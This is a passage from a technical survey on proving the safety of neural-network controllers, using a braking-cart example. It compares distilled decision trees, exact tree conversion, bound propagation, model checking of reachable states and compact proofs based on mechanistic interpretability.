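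In the worst case, the problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as verifying a single network.

Tracking the difference between two networks' scores does not help to prove that they always choose the same action. If their scores for braking and for coasting each differ by at most 0.1, the second network may still score coasting higher where the first scores braking higher by only 0.05. Teuber and colleagues found that the extra calculation made such proofs slower, and they argue that any differential method would have this problem.

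A weaker property therefore requires agreement only where the first network is confident. If that network gives an action at least 90% confidence, the action's score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so small differences between the two networks' scores can't change the choice. On networks that classify particle jets, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. But the property leaves out the states where the first network is undecided, which also matter for a safety proof.

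*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) applies differential verification beyond pruned copies, to bound the error of networks whose units compute polynomials so that they can run on encrypted data. Designers usually estimate from samples how large the values inside such a network can get. In one image classifier, small changes to ordinary inputs pushed the values past these estimates and corrupted the output for about 47% of the inputs. A value of δ estimated from samples could also be too low.

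### Bounding the distance between runs

We can also calculate how far apart the two policies' runs can get, instead of checking whether a proof has enough margin. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, did this for a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's action as little as possible to keep the system out of obstacles. The filter solves an optimisation problem at every moment, so its reachable sets are slow to compute. They trained a network to imitate the filter, computed the network's reachable sets, and widened those sets to contain the filter's. They used the network as the stand-in, but the same argument works when another policy stands in for a network.

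Suppose the two policies' actions differ by at most M. Let ℓ limit how strongly the action affects the motion, and let c limit the rate at which nearby runs separate, with a negative c if they come together. For a constant c other than 0, their theorem limits the distance between the runs at time t to

ℓM(eᶜᵗ − 1)/c.

This is the continuous-time counterpart of the earlier bound for errors in the dynamics model. With ℓ = 1 and M = 0.19, the distance never exceeds 0.19 if c = −1, but if c = 1, the bound after 10 seconds is about 4,185, which is too large to be useful.

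Their first experiment used a point moving in a plane with a circular obstacle. The filter keeps the point out of the obstacle but can leave it stuck on the far side, so they aimed to find which start regions lead to the target. Analysing 12 of these regions took about 2 seconds. Ajeyemi and colleagues call this verification rigorous, but M = 0.19 is the largest error at the 99,472 training points. The error between those points could be larger, so one premise of the theorem remains unproved, although the theorem itself is proved.

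*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) also compares runs. It bounds how far a system under a neural controller can stray from a trusted reference system, even when the controlled system is uncertain.

### Controllers designed to be imitated

A proof may have too little margin for any realistic imitation, so some engineers build in the margin from the start. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, did this for *model predictive control*. Such a controller plans many steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again. In their example, a chemical reactor, planning took 0.71 seconds on average, while a network trained to imitate the controller took 3 milliseconds.

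To create the margin, they choose an allowed error η and make the planner satisfy stricter limits than the real ones. The plan then remains safe even if every action is off by up to η. Their Theorem 5 proves that, under any such errors, the controller satisfies all its constraints and brings the system to a region around the target. The same guarantee holds for a network within η of the controller, without any statistical argument.

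The statistical part is checking that the network stays within η. For the reactor, whose coolant flow can range from 0 to 2, η was 0.0051. Hertneck and colleagues ran the network from 34,980 random start states. They counted a run as good if the network's error stayed within η at every step until the reactor's state reached a region around the target where a simpler controller is known to work. 99.87% of the runs were good. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs are good.

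The theorem doesn't cover the 0.13% of runs that exceeded η, so they may also have been safe. Counting actual failures on the same runs would give a limit at least as good, as it would with disagreements between a tree and a network. The procedure took about 500 hours on one computer. An older way of building in the margin would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no trained network could meet.

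Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical check with a calculation. For any state x, take a nearby training point x*. The network's error at x is at most its error at x* plus the amount by which each policy can change between the two points:

error at x ≤ error at x* + (L₁ + L₂) · |x − x*|,

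where L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the controller and the network. In their reactor example, L₁ is 3.15, L₂ is 3.5 and the allowed error is 0.05. If the error at every training point is at most 0.01, then every state must have a training point within 0.006. The reactor has four state variables, and covering its states this densely took 6.4 million training points. In 16,000 test decisions the largest error was 0.00086, far below the limit.

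This calculation would prove a uniform bound if all its inputs were proved, but some are estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues calculated L₂ from the network's weights, but they estimated L₁ from slopes measured at 10,000 points and could have missed a steeper part of the controller. They also used a grid to estimate the invariant set. The theorem also requires the controller to change smoothly between x and its training point, which dense coverage alone doesn't guarantee.

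The margin restricts the states the planner can use. In another of their examples, a simulated drone moves up and down with a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons, and the design allows the network to be off by 3 newtons. The effect of such errors builds up along a 30-step plan, so by the end the planner must avoid about 31% of the permitted range of altitudes and 37% of the range of velocities.

### Trees jump, but most networks don't

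For a tree with a fixed action at each leaf, δ is the greatest distance, over all leaves, between the leaf's action and the network's outputs on that leaf's box. A verifier can compute δ by finding the range of the network's outputs on each box, but this still requires verifying the network once for every leaf.

*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) does a similar calculation for a network and a controller that is linear within each of many regions. It finds the exact worst-case error with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) had already shown that solving two such programs before deployment can be enough to prove that the network keeps the system stable.

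Trees also put a lower limit on δ. Suppose a tree outputs a on one side of a threshold and a + J on the other. Common networks compute continuous functions, so a network's output is almost the same number v just either side of the threshold. Its distance from the tree is then about |v − a| on one side and |v − a − J| on the other. These distances add up to at least J, so one of them is at least J/2, and no amount of training can bring δ below that.

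The proof carries over to the network if the tree's action margin is at least δ, the bound on their disagreement. If the network is continuous, δ must be at least half of any jump in the tree's output. In the system x′ = x + u, a tree that outputs −0.5 when x is positive and 0.5 otherwise keeps x between −1 and 1, with an action margin of 0.5. Its output jumps by 1, so δ is at least 0.5 and the proof can only just carry over, as it does for the network u = −0.5x. A tree that outputs −0.8 and 0.8 instead is still safe, but its margin is 0.2 and δ is at least 0.8, so its proof can't carry over to any continuous network.

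More leaves make the jumps smaller. A tree with four leaves of equal width and outputs of 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375 has jumps of 0.25. It is within 0.125 of u = −0.5x everywhere, and its margin is 0.375. But halving the width of the leaves in every direction multiplies their number by 2ⁿ for n state variables. Trees with linear functions in their leaves, like the stable cart-pole tree, can approximate a smooth network with fewer leaves.

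### Permitted actions instead of distances

The braking cart has only two actions, so the network can't be slightly wrong. A proof that tolerated a change from braking to coasting at every state would hold for every policy. Instead of a distance, we can use the set of actions that keep the system in the invariant I:

A(s) = {a : f(s, a) is in I}.

The *permitted-action check* tests whether the network chooses an action from A(s) at every state s in I. If it does, the network never leaves I, by the same induction as before.

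The cart's invariant is d ≥ v(v−1)/2, and coasting stays inside it unless d < v(v+1)/2. Braking is therefore compulsory at only six states:

(3,3), (4,3), (5,3), (1,2), (2,2) and (0,1).

With distances up to 20 metres, the invariant contains 80 states, so a network that brakes at these six could do the opposite of the tree at the other 74 and still never crash. Its fidelity across all 80 states would be 7.5%.

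The check also distinguishes between the two networks that each agreed with the tree on 99% of its states. The network that coasts at (5,3) fails the check and does crash, while the one that coasts at (3,2) passes.

A network that passes inherits only the property the invariant was used to prove. For example, from (20,3), the network that does the opposite of the tree brakes at once and stops 17 metres from the wall, while the tree stops 2 metres from it. A property such as "stops within 2 metres of the wall" would carry over only if the permitted actions also guaranteed progress towards the goal.

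For the cart, the check takes six evaluations of the network. If the states are continuous, a network verifier has to prove that the network chooses a permitted action throughout a region. Teuber and colleagues take this approach in the work on provably safe controllers described earlier. They derive open-loop conditions on the network from a safety proof in a logic for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. These conditions can contain polynomials, which most network verifiers can't handle, so the team built a tool called Mosaic that can. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time on a benchmark in which aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. In other scenarios, they found every region where the network breaks the conditions.

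### What the tree contributes

Once we have an invariant I, the permitted-action check needs only the dynamics model and the network, not the tree. The margin result doesn't need the tree either. Whenever its two conditions hold, f(s, ν(s)) is in I for every state s in I, and we could check that directly.

The direct statement can also be true when the margin is too small. The proof about the tree that outputs −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't carry over to any continuous network. But a network that computes u = −0.8x takes x to 0.2x, so it keeps x between −1 and 1.

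The tree is still useful for finding the invariant, because its action is known and constant in each box. However, some proofs about trees produce a set that fits the tree too closely to be useful for the network. For example, an exact reachability analysis of the cart from (20,3) finds only the nine states on the tree's run. In eight of them, only the tree's own action keeps the cart in the set. A network that coasts at (3,2) would fail a check based on this set, although it is safe. Schubert and Höller's searches also compute the states that the ensemble can reach, so their sets may be similarly restrictive.

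The cart's original invariant is large enough to avoid this problem, but we found it from the braking distance, without using the tree.

### What has been shown for trees and networks

Most of the results above concern other pairs of policies:

| Pair | Work | Largest example with a stated size | Basis for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small network | Xiang and Shao | 100 hidden units reduced to 10 | Computed over a region, but the closed-loop algorithm uses half of it |
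| Planner and network | Hertneck and colleagues | 2 state variables | Random runs |
| Planner and network | Alsmeier and colleagues | 4 state variables | Dense training data and partly estimated slopes |
| Safety filter and network | Ajeyemi and colleagues | 2 state variables | Errors at the training points |

VeryDiff proves bounds on the disagreement between two networks, but not in a closed loop. None of this work proves a uniform bound between a network and a tree distilled from it, then uses that bound to extend a closed-loop guarantee from the tree to the network. Exact conversion, where δ is zero, is a separate approach.

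The nearest approach is in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which fits a linear model to the network in each of several regions and adds an uncertainty band that must contain the difference between the model and the network. It then verifies the closed loop with these models in place of the network. A tree with linear leaves and a proved error limit for each leaf would serve the same purpose.

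*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses randomised trees to find boxes of inputs for which a network gives a chosen output. Such boxes could show where a policy always brakes. But the method checks them by sampling, so it guarantees, with high confidence, only that most inputs in a box give that output. Solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

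The comparison can be hard even when one side is a simple tree. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a computer can quickly test whether two single trees always give the same output, but the same test for a tree and a tree ensemble is NP-hard.

Comparing Farooq and Iqbal's drone-control trees with the network would mean checking about 1,800 leaves per tree. A leaf that is a box in the designed features can have a complicated shape in the network's inputs, so the verifier would also have to model the feature calculations. Drones flown by the trees also sometimes collide, so the proof provides no collision-free invariant from which to derive permitted actions.

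## Can the network be verified without a distilled copy?

The permitted-action check needs an invariant and a way to analyse the network, but no tree. Engineers can also prove results about the network itself by converting it exactly into a tree, training it in a form that is easy to verify, analysing it inside the dynamics model, or turning an explanation of its weights into a proof. In each case, the network that will run fills the first blank of the form from the first section, so nobody has to ask whether a copy is close enough.

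### Converting the network exactly

VIPER fits a tree to examples of the network's decisions. A program can instead use the network's weights to calculate a tree that agrees with the network at every input. Each hidden unit has two regimes, and in any region of inputs where no unit changes regime, the network's scores for the actions are linear functions of the input. A tree that first tests the units' regimes and then compares the scores therefore computes the same policy as the network.

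Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build such a tree from the root down. At each node, their algorithm considers the inputs that can reach that node and applies the first rule that fits:

1. *Split on a unit.* If a hidden unit is positive for some of these inputs and not for others, test its sign, starting with the earliest layer.
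2. *Split on the scores.* If every unit's regime is fixed but more than one action can have the highest score, compare two of the scores.
3. *Make a leaf.* If the same action has the highest score throughout, output that action.

Suppose a network for the cart has one hidden unit with output r(8 − d), where r(z) is again the larger of zero and z. This output is the braking score, and the coasting score is always 2.5. The root of the tree tests whether 8 − d is positive. If d is 8 or more, the braking score is 0 and the cart coasts. Otherwise the braking score is 8 − d, and a second test checks whether it exceeds 2.5. The cart brakes if it does, which happens when d is below 5.5, and coasts if it doesn't. The tree has three leaves, and for whole-metre distances it makes the same decisions as the verified tree with threshold 5, so the proof from the first section also applies to this network.

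The algorithm solves linear programs to find branches that no input can reach, and leaves them out. For example, the output of a second unit, r(d − 9), would be zero whenever d is below 8, so the tree would not test that unit on that side. Only three of the four combinations of the two units' regimes can occur.

For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, Chang and colleagues prove that the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. The number of inputs matters much more. A first layer of 32 units has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, conceivable combinations of regimes. With two inputs, at most 529 of them can occur, but with 14 inputs, as for the drones, up to about 1.3 billion can. A particular network may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

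The largest network for which they report a size has two hidden layers of 32 units and controls MountainCar, which has two state variables. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute. They then verified the networks and their trees with step-by-step reachability analysis. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree over 200 steps of MountainCar. It was at most twice as fast over 25 steps of cart-pole, where the network had hidden layers of 8 units.

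Proofs over many steps remain difficult even when the policy is simple. In another test, all the steps of MountainCar were written as one formula, using a network with a single hidden unit and its three-leaf tree. The solver exceeded its limit of 60,000 seconds after 38 steps with the network and after 64 with the tree. On cart-pole, it never got past 10 steps with either kind of policy. The MountainCar proofs also covered a range of starting positions only 0.01 wide, while the standard range is 0.2 wide.

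Chang and colleagues suggest running the network and using the tree only for verification. This works because the two policies are equal in exact arithmetic, although rounding can change the network's decision very close to a boundary. The exact tree is harder to analyse than VIPER's because each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, so the leaves have slanted sides instead of being boxes.

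### Training a network that is easy to verify

Tian and colleagues avoid the conversion by building a simple structure into the network before training. They divide the state space into a grid. The network's first layer replaces the exact state with the boundaries of its grid cell, and the remaining layers turn these boundaries into coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ. The action is then

a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

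where x₁ to xₙ are the exact state variables. The coefficients are the same throughout a cell, so the action is a linear function of the state there.

After training, a program runs the network once for each cell and records the coefficients of that cell's formula. In Tian and colleagues' example with two variables and four cells, one of these formulas is approximately a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂. They prove that the network and the extracted formulas produce the same runs. A verifier for systems that switch between formulas can then analyse the closed loop using the formulas instead of the hidden layers.

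The size of the hidden layers therefore has almost no effect on verification time. On one task with three state variables, verification took 3.24 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and 3.29 seconds for one with four layers of 200. For an ordinary network of the larger size, the verifier Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on one processor core. This 438.6-fold speed-up is the largest in the paper. Another verifier, Polar, took 157 seconds on the same task, so the speed-up over Polar was about 48, but for some small networks it was only 1.4.

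Their hardest task was a drone with 12 state variables. They verified 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the two tools for ordinary networks completed only two steps in two hours. But a grid with a single cell was enough to reach the target reward on this task, whereas cart-pole needed 16 cells. A single-cell policy is one linear formula for each of the drone's three control inputs, so the result is weaker evidence about verifying complicated policies than the number of variables suggests.

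The rewards were similar to those of ordinary networks, and training took about 11% longer on the drone. When Tian and colleagues added noise to the states, rewards fell about as much as they did for ordinary networks, even though a small sensor error can make the action jump at the edge of a cell. A fine grid would be a bigger problem, because ten intervals for each of 12 variables would give a trillion cells.

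The method also can't verify a network that already exists. An engineer would have to train a new one, and if it learned by imitating the old one, the proof would again cover only the new network. The speed-ups therefore come from comparing different policies trained for the same task, not two ways of verifying one policy.

### Running the network in every reachable state

If the model has a finite number of states, a verifier can run the network in each state it can reach, without analysing its weights. Dennis Gross uses the tool COOL-MC, which starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that the action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is the Markov chain produced by the network, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that the property holds in it.

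For the cart network that coasts at (5, 3), this takes eight queries from (20, 3), and the last one leads to the crash. The network could have any design and almost any size, as long as it runs quickly and always gives the same action in the same state. The number of states is the main limit. Gross's largest model has 16,496 states and describes a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that must carry three passengers without running out of fuel. Its networks have two hidden layers of 32 units.

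These networks were an unusual test because large language models had written their weights directly, without training. One experiment required the taxi to finish two jobs and never carry a passenger when it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 37.9% of the states, but it met the requirement with probability 1. A language model then edited the weights to correct the network's actions in the other states. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of all states and met the requirement with probability 0.

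As in the corridor problem, the share of correct choices was high even though the network made a fatal mistake. Storm found the mistake because it checked the route that the network produced. After one more edit, the network met the requirement again.

### Bounding the network over regions of states

A continuous state space has too many states to check one at a time, so a verifier has to check whole regions of states. Predicate abstraction does this for networks that always choose the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state.

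The method first computes the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action within a region. It then converts these limits into limits on the action's probability. For two actions, the probability of the first is at most

e^(highest score of the first) / (e^(highest score of the first) + e^(lowest score of the second)).

If the range of probabilities is too wide, the method splits the region. A model checker then finds the largest failure probability that the ranges allow, which is an upper limit on the real policy's failure probability. The published formula uses 1 minus the lowest score where it should use the lowest score. This error can make the limit too low, so the results below are reliable only if it is a misprint.

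In the first experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The upper limit on the failure probability was 0.63 with rectangular regions and 0 with regions of up to eight sides, so the 0.63 came entirely from the approximation. The other two experiments used hidden layers of 64 units. Their best limits were 0.031 over seven steps for a car following another car and 0.057 over six steps for a pendulum. These horizons were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours.

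*Bound propagation* is faster because it replaces each operation with simple upper and lower limits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the network and the dynamics as one calculation and computes limits on the next state, f(s, ν(s)), for every state s in a box. The dynamics can be equations of motion or another neural network.

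The system x′ = x + u from the previous section shows why it helps to treat them together. Two hidden units can compute the policy u = −0.5x:

u = −0.5·r(x) + 0.5·r(−x).

For x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. If we use only these ranges, u can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 and x′ can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5, so we can't prove that x stays between −1 and 1.

The verifier instead places each unit between two straight lines. For r(x), it can use x as the lower line and 0.5x + 0.5 as the upper one. For r(−x), the lines are −x and −0.5x + 0.5. To find the highest possible x′, we take the lower line for r(x), which has a negative weight, and the upper line for r(−x):

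x′ ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.25x + 0.25.

This is at most 0.5. By symmetry, x′ is at least −0.5, so the network keeps x between −1 and 1 forever. The lines preserve the connection between the state and the action, which the separate ranges lose.

If the limits are too loose, the verifier halves the box and tries again, as VeryDiff does. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once, but the number needed can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The verifier therefore tries to choose the side whose halving will tighten the limits most.

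Bound propagation can also avoid the long horizon if someone supplies a Lyapunov or barrier function, which has to be found separately. To prove stability with a candidate Lyapunov function V from every state in a box where V is below some constant ρ, it is enough to check that each such state leads to another state in the box with a sufficiently lower value of V. These states then form an invariant set, and because each check covers only one step, approximation errors don't build up over the run.

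Li and colleagues can also use the limits during training to favour networks that are easy to verify, because small changes to the network's weights change the limits predictably. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, this produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The proof again covers only the new network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

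Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from a network's weights what calculation it performs. Such an explanation is usually incomplete, but it can still support a proof if the proof allows for everything the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on small transformers. Jason Gross, who led this work, is a different researcher from Dennis Gross.

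Researchers trained 151 transformers on a task called Max-of-K. Each transformer reads four integers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has a single layer, which forms a weighted mixture of the numbers. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

According to the explanation, the transformer gives larger numbers more weight and copies each number into its output in proportion to its weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. If the input contains 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 47. But if it contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only slightly more weight than the three 49s together. Small effects that the explanation ignores, such as each number's position, could then matter.

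A proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a transformer's weights. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the transformer's true accuracy. Because running the program is most of the work, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
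|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the adjustment for averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The first proof checks all 16.8 million inputs and needs no explanation of how the transformer works. The second checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because of how the transformer mixes its inputs. If the transformer is right on all the simplified inputs made from an ordinary input's numbers, with the same largest and last number, then it is right on the ordinary input too. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, but the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage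 points lower.

The shorter proofs use the explanation to treat parts of the calculation separately, rather than checking every combination of three numbers. They assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. Researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of a network that it doesn't cover and measuring the effect. Here, the proof instead replaces those parts with the values that would reduce accuracy most.

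Assuming the worst about each part separately can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes −10y and another contributes 10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is z, so it is never below −0.1. Minimising each part separately gives −10 from the first and −0.1 from the second, a total of −10.1, because it uses y = 1 in the first part and y = 0 in the second. The adjustment in the table moves the average of the second part, 10y, into the first part. The first part is then 0 and the second is z, which gives the correct minimum. In the actual proofs, this adjustment raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

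A better explanation of the network gives a tighter guarantee for the same amount of calculation. Some of the proofs assume that the weight a transformer gives a number depends only on the number's size, and the guarantee was usually tighter for transformers that fit this assumption more closely.

### Errors without a pattern

The weights in the mixture come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, one component is about 620 times larger than the next, so a proof can keep that component and allow for a small error. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The errors in the individual matrices were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

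The same problem appears in simple addition. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If we can't explain why the errors partly cancel, a proof has to use the worst case. The gap between the typical and worst-case totals can grow with every layer, much as the bound on an error in the dynamics model grew with every step.

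Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors cancel. As one remedy, they suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one. That might produce useful predictions for larger networks, but unlike a proof, it would not rule out the worst case.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, a later assessment of interpretability methods, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call compact proofs promising because these proofs take account of many of the qualities that make an explanation good. Jaburi had contributed part of a proof to the 2024 paper. Their argument is about how to judge explanations, so it doesn't show that the method works for larger networks.

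### What happens to the unexplained part

A compact proof and a distilled tree both replace a complicated network with something simpler. The difference lies in how they treat what the simpler version leaves out. Suppose the cart network's score for braking minus its score for coasting is

5.5 − d + e,

where e is a remainder that we can't explain and that may depend on both distance and speed. Without e, the network would make the same decisions as the tree with threshold 5.

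If we can prove that e always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, the network brakes at 5 metres and coasts at 6, so the safety proof holds. If we can prove only that e lies between −1 and 1, the network might coast at (5, 3). A compact proof would have to assume that it does, and would fail. The proof about the distilled tree succeeds in both cases because e doesn't appear in it. A compact proof is therefore weaker when we understand the network poorly, but the proof about a distilled tree can be unchanged even when the tree imitates the network poorly.

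For the cart, a limit on e is similar to a uniform bound between two policies. A compact proof is more flexible, because its explanation doesn't have to be a complete policy and can cover just part of the network.

### The blanks that remain

All these methods put the network in the first blank instead of the tree, but a claim about closed-loop safety still needs the other blanks filled in. The table gives the largest or most demanding example described above for each method.

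| Method | Example | Dynamics model | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conversion, Chang and colleagues | MountainCar, two hidden layers of 32 units | Equations with an approximated cosine | 200 steps |
| Piecewise-linear network, Tian and colleagues | Drone with 12 state variables | Equations of motion | 15 steps |
| Running the network in every reachable state, Gross | Taxi, up to 16,496 states | Finite model with exact probabilities | Unlimited steps until the jobs are done |
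| Ranges of action probabilities, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Car following, two hidden layers of 64 units | Equations of motion | 7 steps |
| Bound propagation, Li and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | Equations or a learned model | Unlimited steps if a one-step condition holds |
| Compact proof, Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer, four integers | None | Average accuracy on single inputs |

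The one-unit cart network makes the same decisions as the verified tree, so it also crashes if the brake responds late or the sensor rounds distances up. Analysing the network more precisely would not prevent these crashes.

The taxi experiments show how much a guarantee depends on the property checked. Six networks completed two jobs with probability 1, but when Gross checked them on three jobs, two of the six completed the third with probability 0. The two-job proofs were correct, but the two-job model ended before the taxi reached the states where those two networks fail.

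A compact proof for Max-of-K needs no dynamics model because it makes no claim about a closed loop. It guarantees average accuracy over inputs, and a cart network with 95% average accuracy could still coast at (5, 3), one of the six states where it must brake. A safety proof would have to show that the network brakes in all six, and we can identify those states only from the cart's dynamics.
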